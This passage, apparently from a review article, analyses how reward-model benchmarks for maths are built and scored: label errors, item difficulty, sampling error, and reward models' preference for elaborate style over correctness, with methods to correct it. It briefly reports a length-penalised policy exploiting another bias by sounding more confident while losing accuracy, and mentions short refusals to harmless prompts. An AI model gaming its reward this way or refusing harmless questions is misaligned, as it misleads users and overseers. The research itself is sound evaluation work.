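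The benchmark keeps only questions to which the policy gives both right and wrong answers. This is reasonable for best-of-N sampling, because the reward model's choice can't affect correctness when the answers are all right or all wrong. It is less suitable for grading single answers, because a grader also has to handle questions that the policy always gets right or always gets wrong.

The questions are also hard for GPT-4o in particular. To measure this bias, Tan and colleagues built a second set of 270 pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers. As a judge, Claude scored 64.3% on GPT-4o's pairs but only 44.8% on its own. GPT-4o scored 56.6% on its own pairs and 53.9% on Claude's, so it trailed Claude on the first set and led on the second. GPT-4o should have done better on Claude's pairs if the only difficulty were judging one's own mistakes. The researchers therefore conclude that Claude's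 pairs are harder in general, which also fits their results for other models. Either way, a comparison between two judges isn't fair if one of them wrote the answers.

*AceMath* includes a benchmark, AceMath-RewardBench (unrelated to RewardBench), that avoids both single authorship and selection. It has 64 answers to each problem, eight from each of eight models. The reward model picks the best of eight answers drawn at random, and its score is the share of problems for which it picks a correct one. The benchmark keeps problems with no correct answer among the eight, so even a perfect reward model would score only 77.2% on average. Taking the most common answer scores 65.0%. Because this range is so narrow, a score of 70% is good here, though it would be mediocre on many other tests.

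### Questions from real users

All of these benchmarks reuse problems from published tests. Malik and colleagues wanted questions that no test had used before, so the maths prompts in RewardBench 2 come from unreleased conversations between people and chatbots. The prompts range from middle-school geometry and physics to university calculus and chemistry.

These questions came without answers, so the researchers had eight models, some of them specialised in maths, answer each question five times. They took the most common result among the 40 as the provisional correct answer. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, then judged which answers matched the provisional one. The researchers used these judgements to assemble one correct and three incorrect answers per question, then checked all 183 items by hand.

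Majority voting identifies the right answer when wrong answers differ from one another, but fails when many models share a misconception. If 22 of the 40 answers about the coat calculated the tax on the original price, the vote would mark $68 as correct and $66 as wrong. The check by hand should catch such cases, but if the researchers discarded them, the benchmark lost the questions that most models get wrong and a few get right. The remaining questions are probably skewed towards those that strong models usually answer correctly, which makes it more striking that leading reward models still fail on about 30% of them.

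The four answers to a question can come from different models, so style could again be a clue to which one is correct. Malik and colleagues tested this on the factuality items by comparing sets of four answers from one model with sets drawn from the whole pool. Neither kind was clearly harder, and reward models' scores on the two kinds were highly correlated (above 0.85). This suggests that mixing models matters little for factuality items, but maths items might behave differently because some models in the maths pool are much stronger than others.

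### When the label is wrong

Programs that mark maths answers usually extract the final result from the text and compare it with the known one. They may fail to match 1/2 with 0.5, and *AceMath* warns that such tools inevitably mark some correct answers as wrong. Users' questions are harder to mark this way because the answers differ in rounding and units, or run to several sentences.

Tan and colleagues found answers that had failed the automatic check only because of their format. If a benchmark paired one of these with a correct answer in the expected format, it would wrongly label the first as incorrect, and a judge could choose the "right" one by format alone. They therefore had a second model, GPT-4o-mini, extract each solution and mark it regardless of format, and they dropped every answer on which the two checks disagreed. When they inspected the disagreements by hand, they found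 that format errors were the cause.

*AceMath* uses another filter for its training data. It ranks the answers with an existing reward model and takes supposedly wrong answers only from those with low scores, because a high-scoring "wrong" answer may be correct. This raised the average score of its smaller reward model slightly, from 67.1% to 67.4%. The same filter would be a bad choice for a benchmark because it would also remove answers that really are wrong but look convincing, which are the ones a test most needs.

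The opposite problem is a correct result reached by faulty reasoning. MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options, so a model can be right about a tenth of the time by guessing. Partly for this reason, Frick and colleagues drop prompts for which less than 10% of a model's answers were correct. They also drop prompts for which more than 90% were correct, because those are too easy. With 32 answers per prompt, this leaves prompts with 4 to 28 correct answers.

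The filter still lets through many prompts on which the model is only guessing. A model that guesses at random among ten options will get at least 4 out of 32 right about 40% of the time. With four options, as on GPQA, about 97% of such prompts would pass. A pair from one of these prompts has two worthless arguments, one of which happens to end in the right letter. A reward model that evaluates the reasoning carefully has no basis for choosing between them unless it can answer the question itself. This may partly explain why most reward models scored below 60% on the GPQA pairs, though the questions are also very difficult.

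Wrong labels limit the score that even a perfect reward model can get. Suppose a share $e$ of the pairs have their labels the wrong way round, and a reward model truly prefers the better answer in a share $t$ of all pairs. If its mistakes are unrelated to the labelling errors, its measured accuracy is

$$a = t(1-e) + (1-t)e$$

For a perfect model, $t = 1$ and the score is $1 - e$, so if 5% of the labels were wrong, it would score 95%. Wrong labels also shrink the differences between models' scores. With 10% of the labels wrong, models with true accuracies of 90% and 80% would score 82% and 74%. A pair with two worthless arguments lowers the maximum score half as much as a pair with swapped labels, because a perfect judge of reasoning would still get it right half the time.

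Items with many wrong answers are more vulnerable, because every additional answer is another chance for a labelling error. Suppose 2% of the answers labelled wrong are really correct, and a perfect reward model chooses at random among the correct ones:

| "Wrong" answers per item | Items where at least one is really correct | Highest score to expect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2% | 99% |
| 3 | 6% | 97% |
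| 9 | 17% | 91% |

The best RewardMATH score in *AceMath* was 68.9%, from the developers' own 72-billion-parameter reward model. Labelling errors on this scale would therefore explain only a small part of the gap between that score and 100%.

Kim and colleagues cite a finding that about 20% of the annotations in PRM800K, the source of RewardBench's maths pairs, are incorrect. Most of these errors probably don't carry over to RewardBench, because PRM800K's annotations are about individual steps, while the answer labelled correct in each pair is a human reference solution. Several models also scored above 95% on the pairs, whereas a model that judged by correctness could score at most 80% if a fifth of the pairs had swapped labels. But high scores don't prove that the labels are right, because a model that recognises human writing would pick the labelled answer even when the human solution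 was wrong.

### Reasoning items without any errors

The reasoning section of *RMGAP*, unlike those of some other benchmarks, contains only correct answers. Its maths problems come from the same set of 500 as RewardMATH's, and its coding tasks come from a standard programming test. Each problem or task has four answers, which the developers confirmed were correct by matching the maths results and running the code.

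The answers differ in style along five dimensions: formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. Each dimension has five levels, and any two answers to the same problem must differ by at least eight levels in total. For example, one answer might be terse and highly technical, and another long, chatty and in everyday language. A language model then reads all four answers and writes a separate prompt for each, which that answer should fit better than the others do. The prompt for the chatty answer might ask for an explanation that a younger sibling could follow. Two paraphrases of each prompt test whether the reward model's ranking stays the same when the wording changes.

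The label therefore records which answer suits the request. This is closest to following instructions, the first criterion in Tan and colleagues' ordering, because the prompt asks for the style. Other language models reviewed the prompts and answers, and people inspected a random 20% of the items.

The best scalar model in the comparison, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, got 65.9% of the reasoning pairs right and picked the best of four answers 42.0% of the time. Its scores on chat were 73.1% and 56.1%. According to the paper, reasoning scores are lower because a derivation or a program leaves less room for variation in style, which makes the four answers harder to tell apart. If so, the labels may also be less certain, since the model that wrote the prompts had to rely on the same small differences.

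These items contain no incorrect solutions, so a score of "Reasoning: 42%" doesn't show that the model usually fails to pick out the correct one. A grader that detected every mathematical error but ignored style would have to guess on all of these items and would score about 25%.

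## Which subtasks are hard and how the scores spread

In 2024, scores on RewardBench's Reasoning section, which combines maths and code, ranged from about 35% to 97%. The section is now close to its ceiling. *Beyond Rubrics* (Yue, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 2026 language model, as a judge with a plain prompt. The model scored 95.5% on Reasoning, higher than on any other section tested, including Safety (88.1%) and Chat Hard (80.1%). This high score is weak evidence that the model can check a solution, because a judge can tell the answers apart by style alone in many of the maths pairs.

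RM-Bench takes both answers to each maths or coding problem from the same model, so it is a better test of whether these subjects are hard. These are the results of the 20 best reward models that Liu and colleagues tested in 2024:

| RM-Bench domain | Average | Range | Average corrected for guessing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety | 88% | 79–96% | 0.75 |
| Chat | 64% | 56–79% | 0.28 |
| Maths | 60% | 51–71% | 0.19 |
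| Code | 54% | 50–59% | 0.08 |

RM-Bench's averages include comparisons in which the wrong answer has the more attractive style, which lowers most of the scores. Even so, models score far higher on safety than on chat, maths or code, which are all hard. The gap between chat and maths is only 4 points, and seven of the 20 models did worse on chat than on maths. The chat items also test correctness, because they contain planted factual errors.

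RewardBench 2 shows a similar pattern. Of the 21 leading models in the updated results that Malik and colleagues published in 2026, 17 score between 60% and 75% on maths, and all 21 score above 88% on safety. But every model scores lowest on precise instruction following, where each prompt includes a constraint such as "Answer without the letter u" and only one of the four answers obeys it. The median score there is 45%, compared with 70.5% in maths and 76.2% in factuality.

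Two models are exceptions to this pattern. Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as a judge, scores 89.8% on maths, its best result in any domain and slightly above its safety score. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash scores 85.2% on maths.

### How the gap changes with prompting and training

In the 2026 results, the gap between maths and safety scores also varies with the judge's instructions. On RewardBench 2, DeepSeek-V4-Flash with a plain prompt scores 70.7% on maths and 68.0% on safety. Yue and colleagues then gave it written guidance for each domain. A language model produced this guidance by studying the judge's attempts at 100 items, proposing several evaluation procedures, keeping the ones that worked best, and adding specific principles. On the remaining items, the judge's score rose by 28 points for safety, 14 for maths, and 31 for precise instruction following.

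Further training can lower safety scores. In *VERA*, Xu, Razak and colleagues (2026) trained a judge from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on about 100,000 labelled comparisons, then updated it with about 31,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, split into five batches. The maths score rose by 3.5 points and the safety score fell from 81.4% to 50.4%, but the overall average fell by less than 2 points.

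| Model on RewardBench 2 | Maths | Safety | Factuality | Precise instructions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Median of 21 leading models | 70.5% | 92.2% | 76.2% | 45.0% |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 69.9% | 96.4% | 74.1% | 41.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89.8% | 88.1% | 75.5% | 61.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, plain prompt | 70.7% | 68.0% | 69.1% | 45.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with guidance | 84.7% | 96.4% | 84.4% | 76.1% |
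| Qwen3-8B judge, before the update | 66.5% | 81.4% | 52.0% | 30.8% |
| Qwen3-8B judge, after the update | 70.0% | 50.4% | 56.0% | 35.0% |

Safety ranges from 27 points easier than maths to 20 points harder, depending on the row. A typical scalar reward model still scores more than 20 points higher on safety than on maths. The gap is about 12 points for a strong judge with good instructions, and there is no such gap for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table omits the frontier models of late 2026, which may well do better on maths than any model listed.

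Safety scores probably swing so much because the right answer depends on a convention about when to refuse. A judge that doesn't know the convention, or has learned a different one from users' votes, can fail many items at once. It can also recover quickly. Xu and colleagues trained their updated judge further on 900 comparisons, with only 24 weight updates, and its accuracy on held-out safety items rose from 49.6% to 86.9%. These comparisons came from other RewardBench 2 items, so the judge was learning this benchmark's convention in particular.

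### Errors that are easy to notice

For harmful prompts in RM-Bench, the chosen answer refuses and the rejected one gives dangerous information. A reward model can often tell these apart from the opening sentence. Xu and colleagues, for instance, identified items whose correct answer was a refusal by searching the first 600 characters for phrases expressing refusal or inability.

A mathematical error is usually less conspicuous. In the example of the discounted coat, "10% of $80 is $8" is true, and a reader has to work through the problem to notice that it doesn't belong there. Liu and colleagues give a similar example from physics, in which two answers differ only in whether Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, which is right, or quantum entanglement, which is wrong. The reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B scored them 4.48 and 4.47.

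Liu and colleagues also examined Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, which rates correctness and verbosity separately. Its correctness ratings clearly separated right answers from wrong ones only in safety. In maths and code, the ratings for right and wrong answers overlapped heavily, even though this was one of the largest reward models available.

Precise instruction following complicates this explanation, because anyone can check whether an answer contains the letter "u". But checking requires searching every word, and a language model processes tokens, which usually contain several letters. Nothing else about the answer reveals the violation. Malik and colleagues took all four answers to each of these prompts from the same model, so that they would be of similar quality apart from the constraint. Difficulty seems to depend on whether a reader would notice the error without deliberately checking for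 it.

The subject alone therefore doesn't determine how hard an item is. *RM-OPD* (2026), a paper on training generative reward models, includes results on RMB, an older benchmark that scores safety and code separately. Six generative reward models all do better on code than on safety. RISE-Judge-Qwen2.5-7B, for example, ranks 84.0% of the code pairs correctly and 80.4% of the safety pairs. RMB's labels record the preferences of people or language models, according to Malik and colleagues' comparison of benchmarks. A judge can therefore get a code item right by choosing the answer the labelers found more helpful, without finding a bug.

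### Why scores bunch together

Reward models that differ in many ways often get nearly the same score. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) lists three scalar models with different base models, two with 7 billion parameters and one with 34 billion. They score 60.0%, 60.3% and 60.4% on the correctness part of PPE, the benchmark by Frick and colleagues, but range from 45.5% to 58.1% on RewardBench 2.

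Scores on hard subtasks bunch together partly because 60% isn't far above chance. When models can't solve most of the items, their choices are mostly random, and their scores converge on 50%. This probably explains why the code scores in RM-Bench range only from 50% to 59%.

Scores can also bunch well above chance if the same items are easy or hard for every model. Suppose that on a best-of-4 test, every leading model succeeds on 60% of the items and has to guess on another 25%. Only the remaining 15% can separate them. A model that guesses on those too will score about 70%, and one that gets them all right about 81%.

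Item response theory, a method from educational testing, can show how common this is. It estimates the difficulty of each item and the ability of each test-taker together. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, applied it to the answers of 114 models on about 21,000 items. The items came from RewardBench, RewardBench 2, RM-Bench, JudgeBench and three multiple-choice tests. The probability that model $m$ agrees with the label of item $i$ is

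$$P(y_{im}=1) = c_i + (d_i - c_i)\,\sigma\big(a_i(\theta_m - b_i)\big)$$

where $\theta_m$ is the model's ability and $b_i$ is the item's difficulty. The slope $a_i$ determines how sharply the item separates stronger models from weaker ones. Very weak models succeed with probability $c_i$, which is often close to chance, and very strong ones with probability $d_i$.

For the maths items in RewardBench 2, Land and Bikel estimate a typical slope of 8.6, on a scale where the models' abilities have a standard deviation of 1. On an item with this slope, $c = 0.25$ and $d = 1$, a model whose ability is 0.2 above the item's difficulty succeeds 89% of the time, and one 0.2 below it succeeds 36% of the time. Only items with a difficulty close to the two models' abilities distinguish between them. If this item were one unit harder, both models would be guessing, and if it were one unit easier, both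 would almost always succeed.

Land and Bikel checked their fit by hiding a tenth of the responses and predicting them. Predicting from the overall success rate alone gives the actual outcomes a geometric mean probability of about 65%. Using each item's own success rate raises this to 71%, and the full fit, which also uses each model's ability, reaches 76%. More than half of the improvement therefore comes from using each item's success rate. This is expected if models mostly find the same items easy or hard, though the figures pool all seven benchmarks and may not hold for maths alone.

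Some items do not distinguish between models. The language models in the panel, excluding dedicated reward models, all gave the same answer on 32% of RewardBench's safety items and 17% of its reasoning items, and that answer was usually correct. The panel included some very weak models, so these items must be easy. The models all agreed on only two of 149 items in the maths domain of RewardBench 2.

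### How far wrong labels explain the scores

Wrong labels can also hold scores down. Land and Bikel flag an item as suspicious if stronger models agree with its label less often than weaker ones do. The share of flagged items varies greatly:

| Domain | Share of items flagged |
| --- | --- |
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | 21% |
| RewardBench 2, factuality | 10% |
| RewardBench 2, maths | 9% |
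| RewardBench 2, safety | 7% |
| JudgeBench, maths | 7% |
| RM-Bench, code | 10–12% |
| RM-Bench, maths | 1–3% |
| RewardBench, Reasoning | under 1% |

To check the flags, Land and Bikel had GPT-5.4 weigh arguments from models that agreed with each label and models that disagreed. It judged 81% of the flagged items, and 3% of the others, to be mislabelled or a matter of taste. If these rates hold in every domain, a perfect judge that disagreed with all such labels would score about 90% on RewardBench 2's maths items and 81% on precise instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 89.8% on maths, so it may have very little room left to improve there.

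These estimates are rough. The same calculation gives a ceiling of 89% for the Focus domain, where several reward models score above 96%. Either many of the flagged labels there are right, or the reward models have learned the benchmark's own standard for a good answer. Strong models can also share a mistake, and six GPQA questions were flagged even though independent experts had confirmed their answers. A ceiling of 90% can't explain why so many models score around 70% on maths. The 81% ceiling for precise instruction following may explain more of the low scores there, but the median is still far lower, at 45%.

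### Shared base models and training data

Many reward models start from the same few base models, and those that share a base tend to have similar maths scores. Of the 21 leading models on RewardBench 2, three built on Llama 3.1 70B score between 69.9% and 71.6% in maths, and three built on Llama 3.1 8B score between 61.7% and 63.9%. A fourth 8B model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scores 77.6%, though Land and Bikel find signs that it may have been trained on benchmark items or tuned too closely to them.

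Malik and colleagues' own training runs also support this. They trained reward models from one base model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, on two preference datasets. Switching from the Tulu data to the Skywork data raised the best Focus score from 71.3% to 93.7% and lowered factuality from 74.3% to 62.9%. The maths score fell only from 62.3% to 60.7%, a difference of three items. Changing the base model had a larger effect on maths. With both datasets combined, a reward model built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, which is good at maths, scored 71.6%, and one built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 61.7%.

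Shared training data may also explain why reward models have similar strengths and weaknesses. Land and Bikel compared each model's results on each benchmark with the model's overall ability. The six dedicated reward models in their panel did better than expected on preference benchmarks, especially RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench's safety items, and worse than expected on multiple-choice maths. Most of these differences were between 0.2 and 0.5 standard deviations, so the weakness in maths is modest. It may also be partly due to the format, since choosing among bare answer options is unlike the comparisons reward models are trained on.

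### Which differences exceed sampling error

When two models both score about $a$ on the same $n$ items, the 95% margin of error on the difference between them is

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{2a(1-a)(1-\rho)}{n}}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between their successes. At 70% on RewardBench 2's 183 maths items, the margin is 9.4 points if the correlation is zero, and 6.6 points if it is 0.5. Land and Bikel left out models whose results were nearly duplicates, and the highest correlation remaining in their panel was 0.78. With a correlation that high, the margin would be 4.4 points.

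Gemini 2.5 Pro's 20-point lead over INF-ORM is therefore real on any assumption. A 4-point lead, such as that of Databricks' PGRM (74.0%) over INF-ORM, could easily be luck. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B's 7.7-point lead over INF-ORM exceeds the margin if the correlation is 0.5, but not if it is zero.

Chance could account for up to about half of the variance in maths scores among the rest of the leading models. Without the two Gemini models, the other 19 scores have a standard deviation of 4.8 points. If all 19 models were equally good, random variation could still produce a standard deviation of up to 3.4 points.

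Comparisons between domains are more reliable. The gap between maths and precise instruction following exceeds sampling error for all 21 models, and the gap between safety and maths does so for all but the two Gemini models. The evidence that maths is harder than factuality is weaker: nine models do clearly better on factuality, the two Gemini models do clearly better on maths, and the other ten show no clear difference.

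The gains from Yue and colleagues' guidance also pass this test. On precise instructions, the 31-point improvement is well outside the margin, although only 60 items were left to evaluate. On maths, with 83 items left, the 14-point improvement is slightly larger than the margin of 12 or 13 points that would apply if the results with and without guidance were uncorrelated.

Published error bars can understate the uncertainty in a score. Xu and colleagues report a maths score of 66.54 ± 0.15 for their 8-billion-parameter judge before the update. The 0.15 is the standard deviation across three training runs tested on the same questions, so it leaves out the variation that comes from the choice of questions. The judge's 31-point drop in safety is far too large for either kind of variation to explain. Its 3.5-point gain in maths exceeds the variation between training runs but might not appear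 on a new set of questions.

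## Preference for style over correctness

Reward models misjudge maths partly because they learn what good answers usually look like. A model that rewards length, neat formatting and confidence tends to score a wrong answer above a correct one when the wrong answer has more of these features.

Liu and colleagues designed RM-Bench to measure this. Its three styles of correct and wrong answer give nine comparisons per item, which fall into three groups:

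| Correct answer's style | Wrong answer concise | Wrong answer detailed | Wrong answer detailed, with Markdown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concise | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| Detailed | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| Detailed, with Markdown | Easy | Easy | Normal |

*Normal accuracy* is how often the correct answer wins when both answers have the same style. *Easy accuracy* covers the three cells in which the correct answer has the more elaborate style, and *hard accuracy* covers the three in which the wrong answer does.

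In the Schrödinger's cat example, the same reward model gets one comparison right and another wrong. URM-LLaMa-3-8B gave 4.48 to the correct answer and 4.47 to one of the same length that wrongly says "entanglement", so it narrowly preferred the correct answer. But it gave 4.66 to a third answer, which repeats the mistake and adds that the cat is "highlighting the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics". The factual error lowered the score by 0.01, while the vague extra clause raised it by 0.19. If the clause added 0.19 to the correct answer too, that version would get 4.67 and easily beat the short wrong answer.

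### Scores below chance

Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B had the highest overall average of the reward models that Liu and colleagues tested in 2024. In maths, its hard accuracy was 28.4%:

| Accuracy on RM-Bench maths | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 87.6% | 65.9% | 28.4% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 76.2% | 60.2% | 43.0% |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 64.9% | 68.2% | 67.4% |
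| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 44.5% | 52.3% | 60.0% |

A model whose scores depended on neither mathematical correctness nor style would get about 50% in all three columns, and with 529 items, chance would rarely move that by more than 4 or 5 points. Skywork's 28.4% on the hard comparisons is much too low to be chance. To be wrong so consistently, a model must be responding to something that the wrong answers have and the correct ones lack, which in the hard comparisons is the more elaborate style. A model that scored answers only by how elaborate their style was would get 100% on the easy comparisons, 50% on the normal ones and 0% on the hard ones.

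Skywork isn't that extreme, and its normal accuracy shows that it can detect some errors. The Bradley–Terry formula gives a rough idea of how the two influences compare. Suppose correctness adds $c$ to an answer's lead and a more elaborate style adds $s$. Then

$$\text{normal} = \sigma(c), \qquad \text{easy} = \sigma(c+s), \qquad \text{hard} = \sigma(c-s)$$

Skywork's normal accuracy implies that $c$ is about 0.66. The other two scores imply that $s$ is between 1.3 and 1.6, so style counted for at least twice as much as correctness. This estimate treats each accuracy as if it were the probability for one typical pair, but the three scores fit the pattern fairly well.

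A good score on the hard comparisons doesn't prove that a model ignores style. SOLAR, a DPO model, got 60.0% on them but only 52.3% when the styles matched. It seems to have preferred plainer solutions, which helps whenever the wrong answer is the elaborate one. By contrast, InternLM2-20B's three scores are nearly equal and all well above chance. But its hard accuracy in chat was only 23.7%, so a model can largely ignore style in one subject and depend on it in another.

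### How preference data teaches style

In the example of the discounted coat, one answer restates the question, numbers its steps and puts the total in bold, while the other is a single line. Someone who doesn't redo the calculation can judge the answers only by these features. They are some evidence of quality, since a detailed answer is often more helpful, but they don't show that the tax is wrong.

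A confident tone can mislead people in the same way. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) describes an experiment in which language models wrote answers that varied in assertiveness. People preferred the more assertive answers, and assertiveness distorted their judgements about which answers contained errors. They gave too little weight to factual accuracy and consistency in their overall preference scores.

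The bias toward longer answers in preference data can be mild. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites earlier measurements in which the longer answer was chosen in 56 to 63% of pairs across open preference datasets. Reward models trained on such data show a much stronger link between length and reward.

Part of this amplification comes from using the scores to rank answers. Suppose the longer answer wins 60% of the time in a dataset, and a reward model can't detect anything else that predicts the labels. The model minimises the Bradley–Terry loss by scoring the longer answer about 0.41 higher, because $\sigma(0.41) \approx 0.60$. That gap accurately reflects how often people choose the longer answer, but ranking depends only on which score is higher, so the longer answer wins every time. The problem should be worst where the model can detect little else, as in difficult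 maths.

The best evidence that the data matters comes from four reward models that Liu and colleagues tested. All four started from the same model with 13 billion parameters, and each learned from about 60,000 comparisons, but the comparisons came from different datasets. Their maths scores were:

| Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot Arena (users' votes) | 88.1% | 50.9% | 13.9% |
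| Stack Exchange (a question-and-answer site) | 85.8% | 51.2% | 15.9% |
| HH-RLHF (ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness) | 70.6% | 56.3% | 36.0% |
| Nectar (a general preference dataset) | 32.1% | 47.8% | 63.6% |

Hard accuracy ranged over 50 points, while normal accuracy stayed between 48% and 56%. So the choice of data greatly changed which style the model preferred, but had little effect on whether it could recognise a correct solution. The Nectar model had the best hard score, but did slightly worse than guessing when the styles matched. In chat, it preferred elaborate answers, and its hard accuracy was 15.9%.

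Better labelling can improve reward models. In an experiment for *Skywork-Reward-V2*, labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised a reward model's average benchmark score by 0.4 points. The gain was 3.2 points when annotators also had guidance for each item, a search engine and language models that could run code. The average covers several subjects, so the effect on maths alone may differ.

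Reading a well-written wrong solution may do little to help even a careful reader see that it is wrong. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) asked 19 undergraduates to judge answers to competition problems. The students were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the final answer and 80.9% when they also saw the reasoning. That difference is small for a study of this size, but the reasoning clearly didn't help them much.

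The same researchers found that training on preferences can make errors harder to spot. They had language models judge answers to grade-school problems before and after reading the solutions. When the model Tulu 3.1 8B had learned only from example answers, the raters rejected 71.7% of the wrong answers they had first accepted once they read its reasoning. After the model was trained on preferences with DPO, they rejected 60.2%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that DPO made the writing more fluent, which removed some of the cues that reveal errors. If annotators then label answers from the more fluent model, they may reward even more convincing mistakes.

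### Separate ratings for correctness and length

One possible remedy is to rate correctness and verbosity separately, so that a reward model can rate a long answer as verbose without rating it as more correct. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward does this, but its correctness ratings for right and wrong answers still overlapped in maths and code.

Nemotron's maths scores depend less on style than Skywork's. The gap between its easy and hard accuracy is 33 points, compared with 59 for Skywork. But its normal accuracy is lower, at 60.2%. A separate rating for correctness can't help much if that rating is often wrong.

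### Later progress on the hard comparisons

Newer reward models do much better. In 2024, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B had a hard accuracy of 46.6% across all four subjects in RM-Bench. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports 70.1% for a model of the same size built on Qwen3-8B, and 86.5% for one built on Llama 3.1 8B. An experimental version of the Llama model reached 93.5%, but the highest scores are harder to interpret because the training data may overlap with the benchmark data.

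These models use the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. Their developers concentrated on the data, starting with 40 million comparisons and selecting 26 million with the help of people and language models. The Qwen3-8B version also has a normal accuracy of 85.7%, 11 points above the 2024 model, so it is better at recognising good answers as well as less sensitive to style. The base model matters too, since a 0.6-billion-parameter version trained on the same data reached only 54.8% on the hard comparisons.

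The overall hard score can still hide weak results in maths, because safety makes up a quarter of it and most models do well there. If the Qwen3-8B version scores about 95% on the hard safety comparisons, it must average about 62% across chat, maths and code.

In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce style bias without collecting new comparisons. They changed the reward model's internal activity while it processed an answer, using a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that breaks a model's hidden states into many features, of which only a few are active at once. To find the features that responded consistently to formatting, they had a language model write 500 answers with Markdown and the same answers without it. They then set the ten strongest features to zero. These features were mostly in the first few layers, and some responded to specific marks, such as the asterisks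 around bold text.

Subtracting the average difference between formatted and plain answers from the hidden states, a cruder version of the idea, lowered one model's overall accuracy from 70.3% to 52.1%. The average difference evidently contained information about quality as well as formatting.

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, leave the hidden states alone and edit the final linear layer. For each attribute, such as length or confidence, they find a direction $C$ along which the hidden state tends to change with the attribute. They then reduce the part of the layer's weights $w$ that points in that direction:

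$$w' = w - \lambda\,\frac{w \cdot C}{C \cdot C}\,C$$

If $\lambda = 1$, the edit removes that part entirely. The researchers choose $\lambda$ for each attribute so that accuracy on ordinary preference data doesn't fall too far. For a new set of answers, their method selects the attributes that influence the rewards most, without labels showing which answers are better. Average hard accuracy over five models rose from 52.5% to 60.8%, compared with about 57% for a method that retrained the models.

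A third approach changes how much each training pair counts. Wang, Donoway and Murfet first train a reward model in the usual way, then sample many slightly different settings of its weights that still fit the training data well. For each training pair $j$ they calculate

$$\chi_j = -\operatorname{Cov}\big(\phi,\; \ell_j - L\big)$$

where $\phi$ is the loss on one group of RM-Bench comparisons, $\ell_j$ is the loss on that training pair, and $L$ is the average training loss. If $\chi_j$ is negative for the hard comparisons, giving pair $j$ more weight should improve the model's performance on them. The researchers solve for a set of weights that should make the model better on the hard comparisons and worse on the easy ones, and retrain it. Some weights come out negative, in which case they swap the chosen and rejected answers.

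They did this once with the subjects combined and once with a separate target for each subject. The table shows the changes in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Method | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *SteerRM*, average of six models | −5.1 | −1.0 | +7.3 |
| Reweighting, subjects combined | −14.0 | −1.5 | +14.2 |
| Reweighting, separate targets | −5.6 | +0.6 | +10.2 |
| Reweighting, separate targets, maths only | −17.2 | −1.8 | +22.7 |

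Other methods show the same trade-off. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) reports that existing corrections for length bias consistently raised hard accuracy on RM-Bench and lowered easy accuracy. Some loss on the easy comparisons is expected, because a preference for elaborate answers helps with those. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) describes a training method that discourages the use of superficial features. It reports that this method scored 64.4% on the hard comparisons, more than 16 points above the next-best method tested.

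### What the corrections leave unsolved

Correcting a reward model's preference for style can go too far. When Wang, Donoway and Murfet combined the subjects, the model became much worse at questions that sound dangerous but are harmless, for which the right response is a full answer and the wrong one is often a short refusal. Easy accuracy on these questions fell from 96.3% to 52.2%, largely because the reweighting had reduced the influence of training pairs in which a long answer beat a short refusal. Separate targets prevented most of this damage but lowered the average score on RewardBench 2 by 4.3 points. In maths, *One Bias After Another* (2026) finds that some leading reward models also overcorrect, penalising correct solutions to grade-school problems for being wordy.

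A correction that works on one kind of prompt may also fail on another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, applied a published length correction to five reward models. On general prompts, it reduced the average strength of the correlation between length and reward from 0.32 to 0.04. On grade-school maths, all five models still gave higher rewards to longer answers to the same problem, and the correction strengthened the correlation in four of them.

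The policy may also exploit a different bias once the first is gone. In another experiment, Lamparth and colleagues trained a small language model with a reward model from the Skywork-V2 family and subtracted a penalty for every token. With the largest penalty, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, but the policy's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty had changed neither confidence nor accuracy. One plausible explanation is that expressions of doubt use tokens, so a policy penalised for length drops them. The effect on maths could differ, since the researchers measured accuracy on factual questions.

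A benchmark of fixed answers can't rule out that a correction has replaced one bias with another. Lamparth and colleagues prove that the same benchmark results are compatible with a successful correction, a shift to another bias, or an overcorrection, because the outcome also depends on the policy. They surveyed 30 published works on reducing such biases, and none reported enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without another replacing it.

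Finally, removing a reward model's preference for style doesn't make it better at recognising correct maths. In the formula above, setting $s$ to zero makes easy, normal and hard accuracy all equal to $\sigma(c)$. For the 2024 Skywork model, that would raise hard accuracy in maths from 28.4% to about 66%, but average accuracy would rise only from 60.6% to about 66%, because easy accuracy would fall. Similarly, in the reweighting experiment, hard accuracy in maths more than doubled, from 21.4% to 44.1%, but average accuracy rose by only about one point, and the model still chose the wrong solution in about 41% of comparisons with matched styles.

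## Whether a judge must be able to solve the problem

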